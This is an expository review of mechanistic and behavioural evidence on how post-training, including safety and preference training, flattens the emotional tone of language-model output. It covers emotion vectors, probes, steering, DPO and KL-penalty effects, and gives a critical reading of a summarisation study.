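# How Safety Training Changes Emotional Tone Inside Language Models: The Mechanistic Evidence

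## What flattened tone means and how researchers look for its cause

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it further to behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. The assistant often writes about emotionally charged subjects, such as death, war or injustice, in a flatter and more cautious tone than the original model, even when it answers in full. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal activity produces its output, have begun to look for the cause inside the model.

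Flat tone is easy to confuse with refusal, but a flat reply still does what the user asked. Suppose a user explains that a warehouse sacked her brother by text message after nine years, an hour before his shift, and asks for a few lines about it. A model might begin vividly with "Nine years, and nobody had the nerve to pick up the phone." It might instead write flatly that losing a job can be difficult and that employers have various reasons for how they communicate. If it refused, it would decline to comment on the dispute. A test that only counts refusals would score the vivid and flat replies as equal. The flat reply is also an example of hedging, which means answering with caveats, balance or qualifications instead of declining. Hedging and flatness often occur together, but a furious reply can contain several caveats and a flat one can contain none.

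Further training can make a model warmer in some respects. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. One tells the user to stop overthinking it, and the other acknowledges the stress before giving advice. Lambert credits training on human preferences with the warmer style. A reply can presumably become warmer and less forceful at the same time.

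### Valence, arousal and intensity

"Flat" can describe a change in valence, arousal or intensity. Valence is how positive or negative a text or an internal representation of emotion is. Arousal is how activated or calm an emotion is, whether positive or negative, so panic and elation are both high in arousal, while gloom and contentment are both low. Intensity is how strongly a text expresses a feeling or judgement. A quiet letter of condolence can be intensely sad but low in arousal. If a tuned model writes sorrow where the base model wrote fury, arousal falls, but valence stays negative and intensity may not change.

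Valence and arousal tend to move together in practice. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) describes a V-shaped layout of emotions that psychologists increasingly use, with neutral emotions at the point and arousal rising as valence becomes more extreme in either direction. A study that scores only valence will therefore pick up some arousal too.

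Tuning can change some measures of emotional tone much more than others. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a base model and three successively more tuned versions of it continue stories from *The New Yorker*, then used a classifier to label the main emotion of each sentence. Conflict fell from about 47% of sentences in the base model to 7.5% in the final version, compared with roughly 20% in the human originals. Neutral sentences rose from about 13% to 45%. Sadness and warmth stayed comparatively steady after the first stage of tuning, so the loss was mainly of agitated emotions rather than negative emotions in general.

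### From base model to tuned model

A base model has learned only to predict text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that representing emotion helps it do this, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. However, a base model does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then drifts into unrelated facts about governors, executive orders and calendars. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from that base model, answers in two sentences.

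Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it produces the tuned model. Lambert divides it into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, in which it learns from comparisons between answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which it receives a reward for answers that a program can check. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful or inappropriate output. It often has no separate stage. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on the model of that name, describes safety examples in both the supervised and the preference stages.

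Preference tuning is a natural place to look for changes in tone, because it judges whole replies. Its usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply, $r$ a score for how well raters would like that reply, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The best possible solution has a simple form:

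$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a vivid or a flat reply, and raters score the flat one 0.2 higher. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds in favour of the flat reply become $e^{0.4}$, about 1.5 to 1, so it appears 60% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds are $e^{2}$, about 7.4 to 1, and the flat reply appears 88% of the time. A mild but consistent preference among raters can therefore become a strong one in the model, and it becomes stronger as the penalty weight $\beta$ gets smaller.

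Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without training a separate model to produce the scores. It works on pairs of replies to one prompt, a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c)-g(y_r)\,]\big)\big]$$

Here $g(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model in training gives to reply $y$ and the probability that the reference model gives to it. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the chosen reply over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. The formula doesn't include the reason the reply was chosen, so if the safer replies in a dataset are also calmer, DPO will push the model towards calm as well as safety.

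### Directions, probes and steering

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, processes text in layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it keeps a residual stream, a running vector of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. A direction is a vector in that space along which a concept such as sentiment varies. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages. Let $h(x)$ be the residual stream at some layer on text $x$, $P$ a set of positive texts and $N$ a set of negative ones. Then

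$$d=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}h(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}h(x),\qquad v=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

The projection $p(x)=h(x)\cdot v$ is a single number that gives a text's position along the direction. A probe is a simple classifier, or a projection like this one, used to detect a concept in the activations.

Probes only observe. In steering, researchers change the activations while the model runs and watch what happens to the output:

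$$h'=h+\alpha s\,v \quad\text{(adding the direction)},\qquad h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v\quad\text{(removing it)}$$

The factor $s$ is the average length of the residual stream vector at that layer. Sofroniew and colleagues measure steering strength in units of $s$, so $\alpha=0.5$ adds a vector half as long as a typical activation.

The same group popularised emotion vectors, which are directions for single named emotions. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters feeling that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, so that the story had time to convey the emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Finally, they removed components that also varied a lot across emotionally neutral text.

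Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, that one direction captured most of sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small base models. They derived the direction from template film reviews and tested it on real ones. Removing it eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews. Pushing the model further toward the negative end made its continuations of a glowing review steadily more hostile. The size of the effect depended on how they derived the direction. When they swapped the direction's value between paired positive and negative phrases, a direction they had optimised for this purpose flipped 53.5% of the outputs, while one computed as a simple difference of averages flipped 17.4%.

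Neither family had been through assistant training, so that training cannot have produced the sentiment direction. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found similar evidence in a larger base model, Google's Gemma 2 27B. When Hollowell repeated the emotion-vector procedure on it, the main axis of variation correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72. The correlation for arousal was 0.67, but only with all 171 emotions included and only in late layers, and Hollowell did not count it as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) also reports that arousal readings depend heavily on which model wrote the stories. Claims about a change in valence inside a model are therefore better supported than claims about arousal.

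A single direction also leaves out much of what people mean by tone. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 3,536 short texts from 221 events, giving each event a good and a bad outcome and varying the register (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained, among others). The average difference between good and bad pointed almost the same way in every register (median cosine similarity 0.953 to 0.975, where 1 means identical). But in individual pairs, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference, and part of the remainder varied with register. When the researchers steered Llama along the tone components of that remainder, blind judges chose the steered text as the better match for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and the text kept its positive or negative sense 98.7%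 of the time. A tuned model could therefore become more restrained without changing its score on a valence probe, so a null result on valence alone would be weak evidence against flattened tone.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid having to choose the concept in advance. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary,

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,u_i$$

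where $b$ is a constant, $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any given text. Many of the features are interpretable. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites earlier work that found thousands of them with emotional, social and moral content. Model diffing is the comparison of two related models' internals to find what training changed. It can use any of these tools, including the crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once.

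### Five explanations of flat tone

Several different internal changes could produce the same flat reply. The labels below distinguish these changes, and each label is followed by the results we would expect from a probe and from steering if that change had occurred.

| Explanation | Change inside the tuned model | Expected from a probe | Expected from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Average activation along an unchanged direction moves | Same order and same gaps between texts, different average | One constant push restores the tone on all prompts |
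| Compression | The spread along an unchanged direction narrows | Same order, smaller gaps | A constant push fails; stretching the gaps works |
| Erasure | The concept leaves no readable trace | Even a newly trained probe does no better than chance | Removing the old direction has no effect; adding it helps only if later layers still respond |
| Disconnection | The direction remains but no longer drives output | Readings match the base model's | A push that changes the base model's tone barely affects the tuned model's |
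| Refusal spillover | A partly active refusal signal changes the tone | Refusal readings rise on charged prompts that the model still answers | Removing the refusal direction restores the tone |

For example, suppose an angry, a neutral and a joyful text have projections of −3, 0 and +3 in the base model. If their projections in the tuned model are −4, −1 and +2, that is a shift. The average has dropped by 1, but the angry and joyful texts are still 6 apart. If the projections are instead −1, 0 and +1, that is compression. The average is still 0, but the angry and joyful texts are now only 2 apart.

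The remedies differ accordingly. Adding 1 to every reading undoes the shift exactly. No constant undoes the compression. Adding 2 to the compressed values gives +1, +2 and +3, which puts the joyful text back in its place and moves the angry one to the positive side. A researcher who tried this only on joyful prompts would think it had worked. The compressed model needs its gaps stretched:

$$h'=h+(k-1)\,(p(x)-m)\,v$$

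where $m$ is the average projection and $k$ the stretch, which is 3 in this case. Real models may well show both changes. Fitting a line, tuned reading $=a\times$ base reading $+\,b$, separates them, since $b$ captures the shift and an $a$ below 1 the compression.

Probing studies most often report classification accuracy, which is a poor measure of either compression or a shift. A probe that labels everything above zero positive would sort the compressed angry and joyful texts as well as it sorted the originals, so its accuracy would not reveal the compression. In the shifted model, it would label the neutral text negative, which looks like damage even though the texts remain exactly as far apart as before. Changes in overall scale can also mislead, because if tuning shortens all of a model's activations, every projection shrinks whether or not emotion in particular has been affected.

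Researchers can mistake an outdated probe for erasure, because a probe fitted to the base model may lose accuracy after training even if the information is still there. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked a different kind of information, which task a prompt had assigned to which name, while a model trained on coding rewards. The accuracy of the probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, but probes refitted at each step ended at 0.792. Refitting removed about half of the apparent loss, so a claim of erasure needs a fresh probe. Claims of shift or compression assume that the direction hasn't changed, so researchers have to check that the base and tuned directions still line up before comparing projections.

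Disconnection has been seen outside emotion. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier study of a model that had been trained with DPO to avoid toxic language. The model still had the vectors that promoted toxicity, but it had learned offsets that bypassed them. Du, Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned models themselves, and found that the direction for refusal changed while the one for truthfulness barely did. So it is at least plausible that emotion directions survive tuning but lose some of their effect.

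Evidence for disconnection needs careful interpretation because a probe can succeed just by detecting emotional words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averages of static word vectors, which involve no language model, reproduce much of the evidence that emotions can be decoded, even from stories that never name the emotion. A probe on a sad prompt may therefore be detecting little more than sad words. Both the base and the tuned model receive those words, so both probes can succeed, and the match looks like an intact emotion representation that the tuned model fails to use. Probing each model's own reply can mislead in the other direction, because a flatter reply contains fewer emotional words and will lower the reading whatever the cause. Giving both models identical text removes that problem. To address the problem with prompts, it helps to take the reading just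 before the reply begins, as Sofroniew and colleagues did in some of their tests, and then to steer the model.

Steering results can mislead because a strong enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. Even if a push has the intended effect, the model may not normally rely on that direction. A fair test includes a random direction of the same length, a range of strengths, and the same push in the base model.

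### Why a comparison with the base model cannot single out safety training

Most studies compare a base model with a finished tuned one. The tuned model has been through instruction following, character training, preference tuning and often reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with safety training mixed in. Any of these could flatten tone. A model might sound flat simply because it has learned to give orderly, useful answers. Post-training also does not always change tone in the same direction. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that post-training raised expressed frustration in Gemma and lowered it in two other model families, Qwen and OLMo.

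The format of the prompt usually changes as well. In the story experiment, Li and colleagues gave the base model raw text and the tuned versions an instruction in a chat template, so they treat the change from the base model to the first tuned version as a combined effect of training and format. Comparisons across companies are even harder to interpret. Hollowell notes that Gemma 2 27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ in model family, developer and whether they had assistant training.

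Intermediate checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each training stage, help researchers find which stage caused a change. They are scarce, but *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) identifies OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, as a notable exception. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice that loses sight of what the user is trying to achieve, compares checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. On questions that combined a practical constraint with distress, the model failed in this way 52.3% of the time both as a base model and after supervised fine-tuning, but 13.8% of the time after DPO. On a separate set of empathy questions, most of the improvement came at the supervised stage, where failures fell from 91.4% to 31.4%, probably because the model had learned to answer instead of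 continuing the text. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown that the two improvements came mainly from different stages.

Even within a single training stage, such as DPO, the data can reward accuracy, style, brevity and harmlessness together. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that differences between public checkpoints do not isolate the effect of any one training objective. Li and colleagues give the same caution about their own results, which show at which stage the flattening occurs but not which data or rewards caused it.

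To attribute flat tone to safety training specifically, researchers have to vary the safety training and keep everything else fixed. *Llama 2* describes an experiment in which its developers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples constant, increased the safety data in steps from none to the full set of about 100,000 examples, and looked at the effect on general performance, especially helpfulness. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released their training data, their code and the checkpoint from each stage, so outside researchers can retrain a model with only the safety examples left out. They could then run the same emotion probes and steering tests on both versions to measure what the safety data contributes to flat tone, at least for that model and training recipe.

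## Replies, essays and summaries: how flat the writing is

How flat a tuned model sounds depends on what it is writing and how researchers measure flatness. Tuned models mostly answer angry social media posts calmly, but they add emotional words when they edit student essays. The most direct evidence that preference training flattens text comes from summaries, but the accompanying explanation conflicts with the mathematics of the training objective.

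### Calm replies to angry posts

In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change and gave them to four tuned models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the continuation task, the model had to imagine being the author and expand the passage. In the response task, it received the post with no instruction and answered as a chatbot would. A classifier then labelled each text as anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, surprise or neutral.

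When Gemma continued Reddit comments, it kept the original emotion for 34% of the angry ones, 38% of the fearful ones and 13% of the sad ones. When it replied to the comments instead, more than half of its replies to each emotional category were neutral. The other models also tended to turn negative posts into neutral or positive text, and the shift towards neutral was stronger in Llama 3.3 than in Llama 3.

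Some of this calm comes from the task. Xu and colleagues compared each reply with the post it answered, not with a human reply to the same post, and people who answer a furious comment are often not furious themselves. The continuation task is a better test of damping, but if researchers pick out texts that a classifier has labelled angry, the next text on the same subject will often get a different label, whoever writes it. Neutral comments changed label too, with only 40% staying neutral in Gemma's continuations and the rest gaining an emotion.

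Xu and colleagues report that the overall proportion of anger rose in every case, but that emotional intensity was lower in most of the models' output. Their intensity score was the classifier's probability for each emotion, which measures how sure the classifier is that a text is angry more than how angry the text is. A furious sentence followed by three calm ones could easily score low. The study supports the claim that chat replies are calmer than the posts they answer. It is much weaker evidence that tuned models reduce emotion in general, and it included no base models, so it cannot show that the calm comes from post-training.

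Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, setting model replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit against replies written by people and including several base models. A classifier trained to tell the two apart was right at least 85% of the time for every model, but it was least accurate on the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus. In a separate analysis of style, toxicity was one of the most useful features for telling nearly every model's replies from people's. Models and people also differed in their use of words for positive emotion, affection and optimism.

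This fits only loosely with the idea that post-training moves the tone of replies away from human tone. The classifier could have relied on length, hashtags or emoji instead of emotion. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was among the harder models to detect, yet it had one of the highest counts of topical and emotional categories in which its replies differed from human ones.

How flat a tuned model seems also depends on which human writing it is compared with. Li and colleagues ran their story experiment, which found a collapse of conflict after tuning, on two collections of non-professional fiction as well. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up about 41% of sentences in the *New Yorker* originals, but only 23% to 26% in the other two collections. When the final tuned model continued *New Yorker* stories, the figure was about 20%, far below that of the professional literary writers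 but only a little below that of the others.

The tuned model also hardly adjusted to its source. The human collections differed by up to 17.8 percentage points on this measure, while the model's continuations of them differed by at most 3.3. Li and colleagues found the same loss of agitated emotion when they compared base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. For Llama, the share of agitated emotion on *New Yorker* stories fell from 68.4% to 35.3%.

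### Edited essays with more emotional words

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and then revised after feedback from an expert. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts using the same feedback, and the researchers compared the models' revisions with the students'. They measured emotion with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment.

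The models' revisions raised the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and the density of negative words by 24% to 38%. The students' own revisions typically changed any emotional category by less than 5%. But the models made the essays more impersonal. They cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and raised the share of adjectives by 57% to 90%.

One student wrote of the "death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber", which GPT-5-mini changed to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". The new version doesn't mention the woman and could come from an insurance report. In a sentiment score based on a word list, "fatal" and "collision" together would probably still count as at least as negative as "death".

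The density of emotional words can also rise without any new ones being added. If an editor deletes ten pronouns and articles from a 100-word passage that has five positive words, the density of positive words goes from 5% to about 5.6%, an increase of 11%. This effect probably explains some of the rise, but it isn't enough to explain all of it.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Xu and colleagues' classifier chose one dominant emotion for each text, so an essay with more praise and more warnings could score higher on both of the lexicon's sentiment counts and still be classified as neutral. The tasks also differ, since improving an argument can mean strengthening its claims, while answering an angry stranger calls for a calm tone. Neither study ran both measures on both sets of texts, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

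Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were neutral on the question 68.9% more often than essays by people with no access. The participants chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have used it more. An essay can also be emotional without taking a side, so a neutral stance doesn't show that the tone was flat.

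### How far the tone moves on request

A more direct way to measure flatness is to ask a model for a particular strength of emotion and compare its output with the request. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to match a requested valence and arousal, each on a scale from −1 to +1. They then varied the request and measured the emotion in the output with a separate model. Their main statistic, gain, is the slope of achieved emotion against requested emotion, so a model that followed requests exactly would have a gain of 1.

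The gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. When asked for the most positive tone possible, the model reached a valence of only about +0.19. Requested and achieved valence still correlated at 0.94, because the model nearly always put its replies in the right order. The low gain is the output equivalent of compression, and correlations alone would not have revealed it.

Kim and Khalid trace the low gain to the replies available during training. For each prompt, they sampled candidate replies from the Instruct model and trained it to prefer those closest to the target. The most extreme candidates for each prompt had an average valence of only about 0.22, positive or negative, so few strongly emotional replies were available for DPO. When they spread the targets evenly across the whole range and sampled more candidates at a higher temperature, the valence gain rose to 0.40. The model,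 which had called good news "a very encouraging development", now began its replies with "I'm thrilled to hear about".

The arousal gain barely moved, at 0.14, and varied a lot between training runs. The model that scored arousal was less accurate than the one that scored valence, so some of that variation may be noise. Kim and Khalid changed the targets, the temperature and the number of candidates together, so they cannot tell which change helped most. Their candidates came from a model that had already been post-trained. The experiment shows how DPO can fail to restore strong emotion, but it doesn't show where the original flatness came from.

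### Summaries before and after preference training

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, compared models immediately before and after preference training. This comparison avoids many of the other differences between a base model and a finished assistant. They used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, selecting only texts with a clear positive or negative sentiment. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models further with either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO maximised the objective from the first section, which is a reward model's prediction of how much people would like a summary, minus a KL penalty. For a summary $y$ of a source text $x$, the penalty was $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in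 training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the supervised model.

Their main measure was sentiment variance. A classifier gives each summary $i$ a sentiment score $s_i$, and the variance is the average squared distance of those scores from their mean $\bar{s}$:

$$\text{SV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2$$

If all the summaries drift towards neutral, the variance falls. The results below also include ROUGE-L, a standard measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. The percentage changes are calculated from the reported variances.

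| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from supervised | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 0.210 | – | 35.8 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% | 36.2 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% | 36.8 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% | 37.1 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% | 36.4 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% | 36.7 |

Krasitskii and colleagues summarise these as reductions of 30% to 40% for PPO and 25% to 30% for DPO, which understates the range in both cases. But variance is a squared quantity, so percentage drops in variance exaggerate the change in the scores themselves. A 42% drop in variance means the typical distance from the mean fell by about 24%.

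Sentiment variance measures only how much the scores differ from one another, so it can't detect a shift that adds the same amount to every score. It would also be zero for a model that made every summary equally angry. Two other results make the neutral reading more convincing. The gap between source and summary sentiment widened after PPO, from 0.082 to 0.145 on a measure that is zero when the two distributions match. Three human annotators also rated 50 pairs of summaries for expressiveness, giving the supervised model an average of 3.4 and the PPO model 2.1, though Krasitskii and colleagues don't state the rating scale.

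Preference training therefore probably flattened these summaries. The size of the effect is less certain because the paper gives no error bars and does not report the two models separately. The design also isolates the effect of preference training as a whole, not of safety training, and the preferences were about what makes a good summary.

Krasitskii and colleagues' comparisons between languages are hard to use because their paper gives no baselines by language. They say that the flattening was worst in languages with complex word forms, such as Finnish and Hungarian. Yet after training, the Finnish and Hungarian summaries varied more than the English ones, with variances of 0.163 and 0.175 against 0.121. They could still have lost more variance if they had started higher. To match the 42% drop in the main PPO result, the supervised baselines would need to have been about 0.283 for Finnish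 and 0.304 for Hungarian.

The comparison of summary types is similarly confusing. According to the text, sentiment variance fell most in abstractive summaries, which rephrase the source, while extractive ones, which copy sentences from it, preserved sentiment better. Yet the reported variance is higher for abstractive summaries (0.208) than for extractive ones (0.142). Both claims would make sense if "variance" in these two comparisons meant the amount of drift, with higher numbers worse, but the supervised baseline, at 0.210, would then be the most distorted model.

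### Does the KL penalty cause the flattening?

Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty. They argue that it suppresses rare and unpredictable words, and that emotional words are often of this kind. To support this, they split the gradient, the signal that updates the model's weights, into three parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+\beta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}+\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}}$$

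The last part comes from PPO's clipping rule, which limits how far a single update can move the model. The researchers then estimated how much each part raised or lowered the probability of emotional words, summing the effect over 50 steps between two sets of weights. They conclude that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative attribution on those words.

The table behind that figure doesn't support this reading. For the KL penalty, 18% of the attribution is positive and 82% is negative. The split is 42% to 58% for the reward model and 25% to 75% for clipping. Each pair adds to 100%, so the 82% appears to be the negative share of the KL penalty's own attribution rather than its share of all the negative attribution. If the three parts had equal total weight, that share would be about 38%. The paper doesn't report the weights, so nobody can calculate the real share.

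These scores also can't have come from the printed formula, which takes the derivative of each part of the loss with respect to the log-probability of a word. The KL part is a sum of log-probabilities minus a constant, so its derivative is 1 for every word, emotional or not. The reward for a finished summary doesn't depend on the word's probability, so its derivative is zero. Without the code, it is hard to know what the software calculated instead or what the percentages mean.

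The results for different values of $\beta$ are an even bigger problem for the explanation. The KL penalty pulls the model towards the supervised model, which was the most expressive in the experiment, so a larger $\beta$ should preserve more sentiment. In the best solution to the objective, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also derives, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ from the first section has less effect as $\beta$ grows.

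A small example shows how the variance ought to behave. Suppose half the posts are positive and half negative. A vivid summary scores +1 or −1 to match its post, and a flat one scores 0, so the sentiment variance is simply the share of vivid summaries. Suppose also that the supervised model writes vividly half the time and that the reward model scores flat summaries 0.2 higher. At the three penalty weights used for PPO, the best solution gives:

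| β | Variance in the example | Variance reported for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.184 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.121 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.073 |
| Supervised model | 0.50 | 0.210 |

In the example, the variance rises back towards the supervised model's as the penalty grows. With more complicated rewards, it may not necessarily rise with every increase in the penalty, but a strong enough penalty must eventually bring it back to the supervised level. The reported variance and ROUGE-L instead move away from the supervised model's values, and the DPO results show the same puzzling trend.

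The claim about rare words has a related flaw. The KL penalty on a word depends on how its probability compares with its probability under the reference model, here the supervised model, not on how rare it is. If the model in training uses a word less often than the supervised model did, the logarithm of that ratio is negative, and the penalty becomes a small bonus whenever the word appears. So if emotional words have become rarer than they were in the supervised model, the KL term should on average encourage them.

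A KL penalty can fail to prevent flattening. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can concentrate on a narrow set of high-reward replies while its KL divergence from the reference model stays small. This does not show that the penalty causes the flattening.

Other work mostly agrees that the penalty protects variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it preserves diversity when the original model is reasonably capable, but lowers training accuracy somewhat. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.075 made the output of Gemma 2B more varied, although two values are weak evidence of a trend. These studies measured variety of output, not sentiment. However, some summarisation runs have produced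 less varied text as the penalty rose. The trend that Krasitskii and colleagues report is therefore possible, but it needs an explanation that they don't give. The setting labelled $\beta$ may have worked the other way round in their code, with higher values letting the model move further from the supervised one.

The reward model seems a more likely cause. Krasitskii and colleagues suggest that people disagree about emotional wording, so neutral wording is more likely to get a good average score. Preference training can also make summaries less varied. In the curiosity experiments, it reduced a measure of distinct word sequences in Gemma 2B's summaries of Reddit posts from 0.40 to 0.21. A direct test would compare the reward model's scores for a vivid and a flat version of the same summary, equally accurate and equally long. Krasitskii and colleagues report no such test.

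The KL penalty could still preserve flatness, but only if the reference model is already flat, because reweighting can't do much to raise the probability of a vivid reply that the reference model almost never produces. This explanation fits Kim and Khalid's near-neutral candidates, though they kept $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and so did not test the penalty. It does not fit the summarisation study, where the reference model was the most expressive.

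### Relaxing the penalty on emotional words

Because they blame the KL penalty, Krasitskii and colleagues propose weakening it for emotional words only. They replace $\beta$ with

$$\beta\,\big(1-\gamma\,I_{\text{sent}}(t)\big)$$

where $I_{\text{sent}}(t)$ is 1 if a lexicon or classifier marks the word $t$ as emotional and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma=0.3$, emotional words incur 70% of the usual penalty, and with $\gamma=0.5$ they incur half of it.

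Sentiment variance rose from 0.121 under standard PPO to 0.158 with $\gamma=0.3$ and 0.167 with $\gamma=0.5$, while ROUGE-L fell from 36.8 to 36.5 and 36.3, respectively. Human annotators rated the summaries from the modified training at 2.9, compared with 2.1 for the standard PPO model and 3.4 for the supervised model.

Krasitskii and colleagues describe this as reducing drift by 18.2% and 21.7%, but they do not explain the calculation. PPO had lowered the variance by 0.089, and the modified versions regained 0.037 and 0.046 of that, or 42% and 52%. Dividing the same gains by the supervised baseline of 0.210 gives 17.6% and 21.9%, close to the published figures but not equal. If the variances are right, the modifications reduced drift by more than the paper reports.

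It is less clear that the improvement came from singling out emotional words. The standard model in this comparison has the same scores as the PPO run with $\beta=0.10$. Halving the penalty on every word ($\beta=0.05$) gave a variance of 0.184 and a ROUGE-L of 36.2, while halving it only on emotional words gave 0.167 and 36.3. The simpler change restored more of the variance in sentiment for almost the same loss in ROUGE-L. The puzzle about $\beta$ also applies to this fix. If a stronger penalty does flatten these summaries, weakening it should help, but the standard theory predicts that weakening it on emotional words would make those words even rarer. Researchers should replicate the $\beta$ results before anyone adopts the fix.

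### From flat text to the inside of the model

None of these studies examined activations. Krasitskii and colleagues come closest to identifying a mechanism, but their method divides up the training signal. Even if it were sound, it would show which part of the objective changed the weights, but not how those changes affected the model's representation of emotion.

Suppose a supervised model's summary describes a post as "deeply concerning", and the preference-trained model's summary has a plain statement of fact instead. Training could have erased the alarm inside the model, compressed it or disconnected it from the output. Any of these could produce the same change in wording and the same sentiment variance. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the most likely wording, can also make the output flatter without any change to the model. We need the probing and steering tests from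 the first section to distinguish these cases.

The choice of texts also limits what these studies can show about safety training. The texts covered climate change, self-driving cars, money and happiness, short fiction, news and everyday Reddit posts. Some of these topics are contentious, but nobody chose them for being topics a model might treat as dangerous. The studies leave out the balanced answers that tuned models give to political questions, and they weren't designed to examine the wording of refusals. Xu and colleagues don't mention removing refusals, which their classifier would probably have labelled neutral.

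A better test would pair texts that are equally emotional but differ in how sensitive their subjects are. One writer might be furious about a cancelled train and another about a neighbour they want to hurt. If safety training causes the flat tone, replies to the second writer should lose more intensity than replies to the first, even when the model answers both in full. If both lose the same amount, the cause is more likely to be a more general effect of post-training.

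## Claude Sonnet 4.5: emotion vectors before and after post-training

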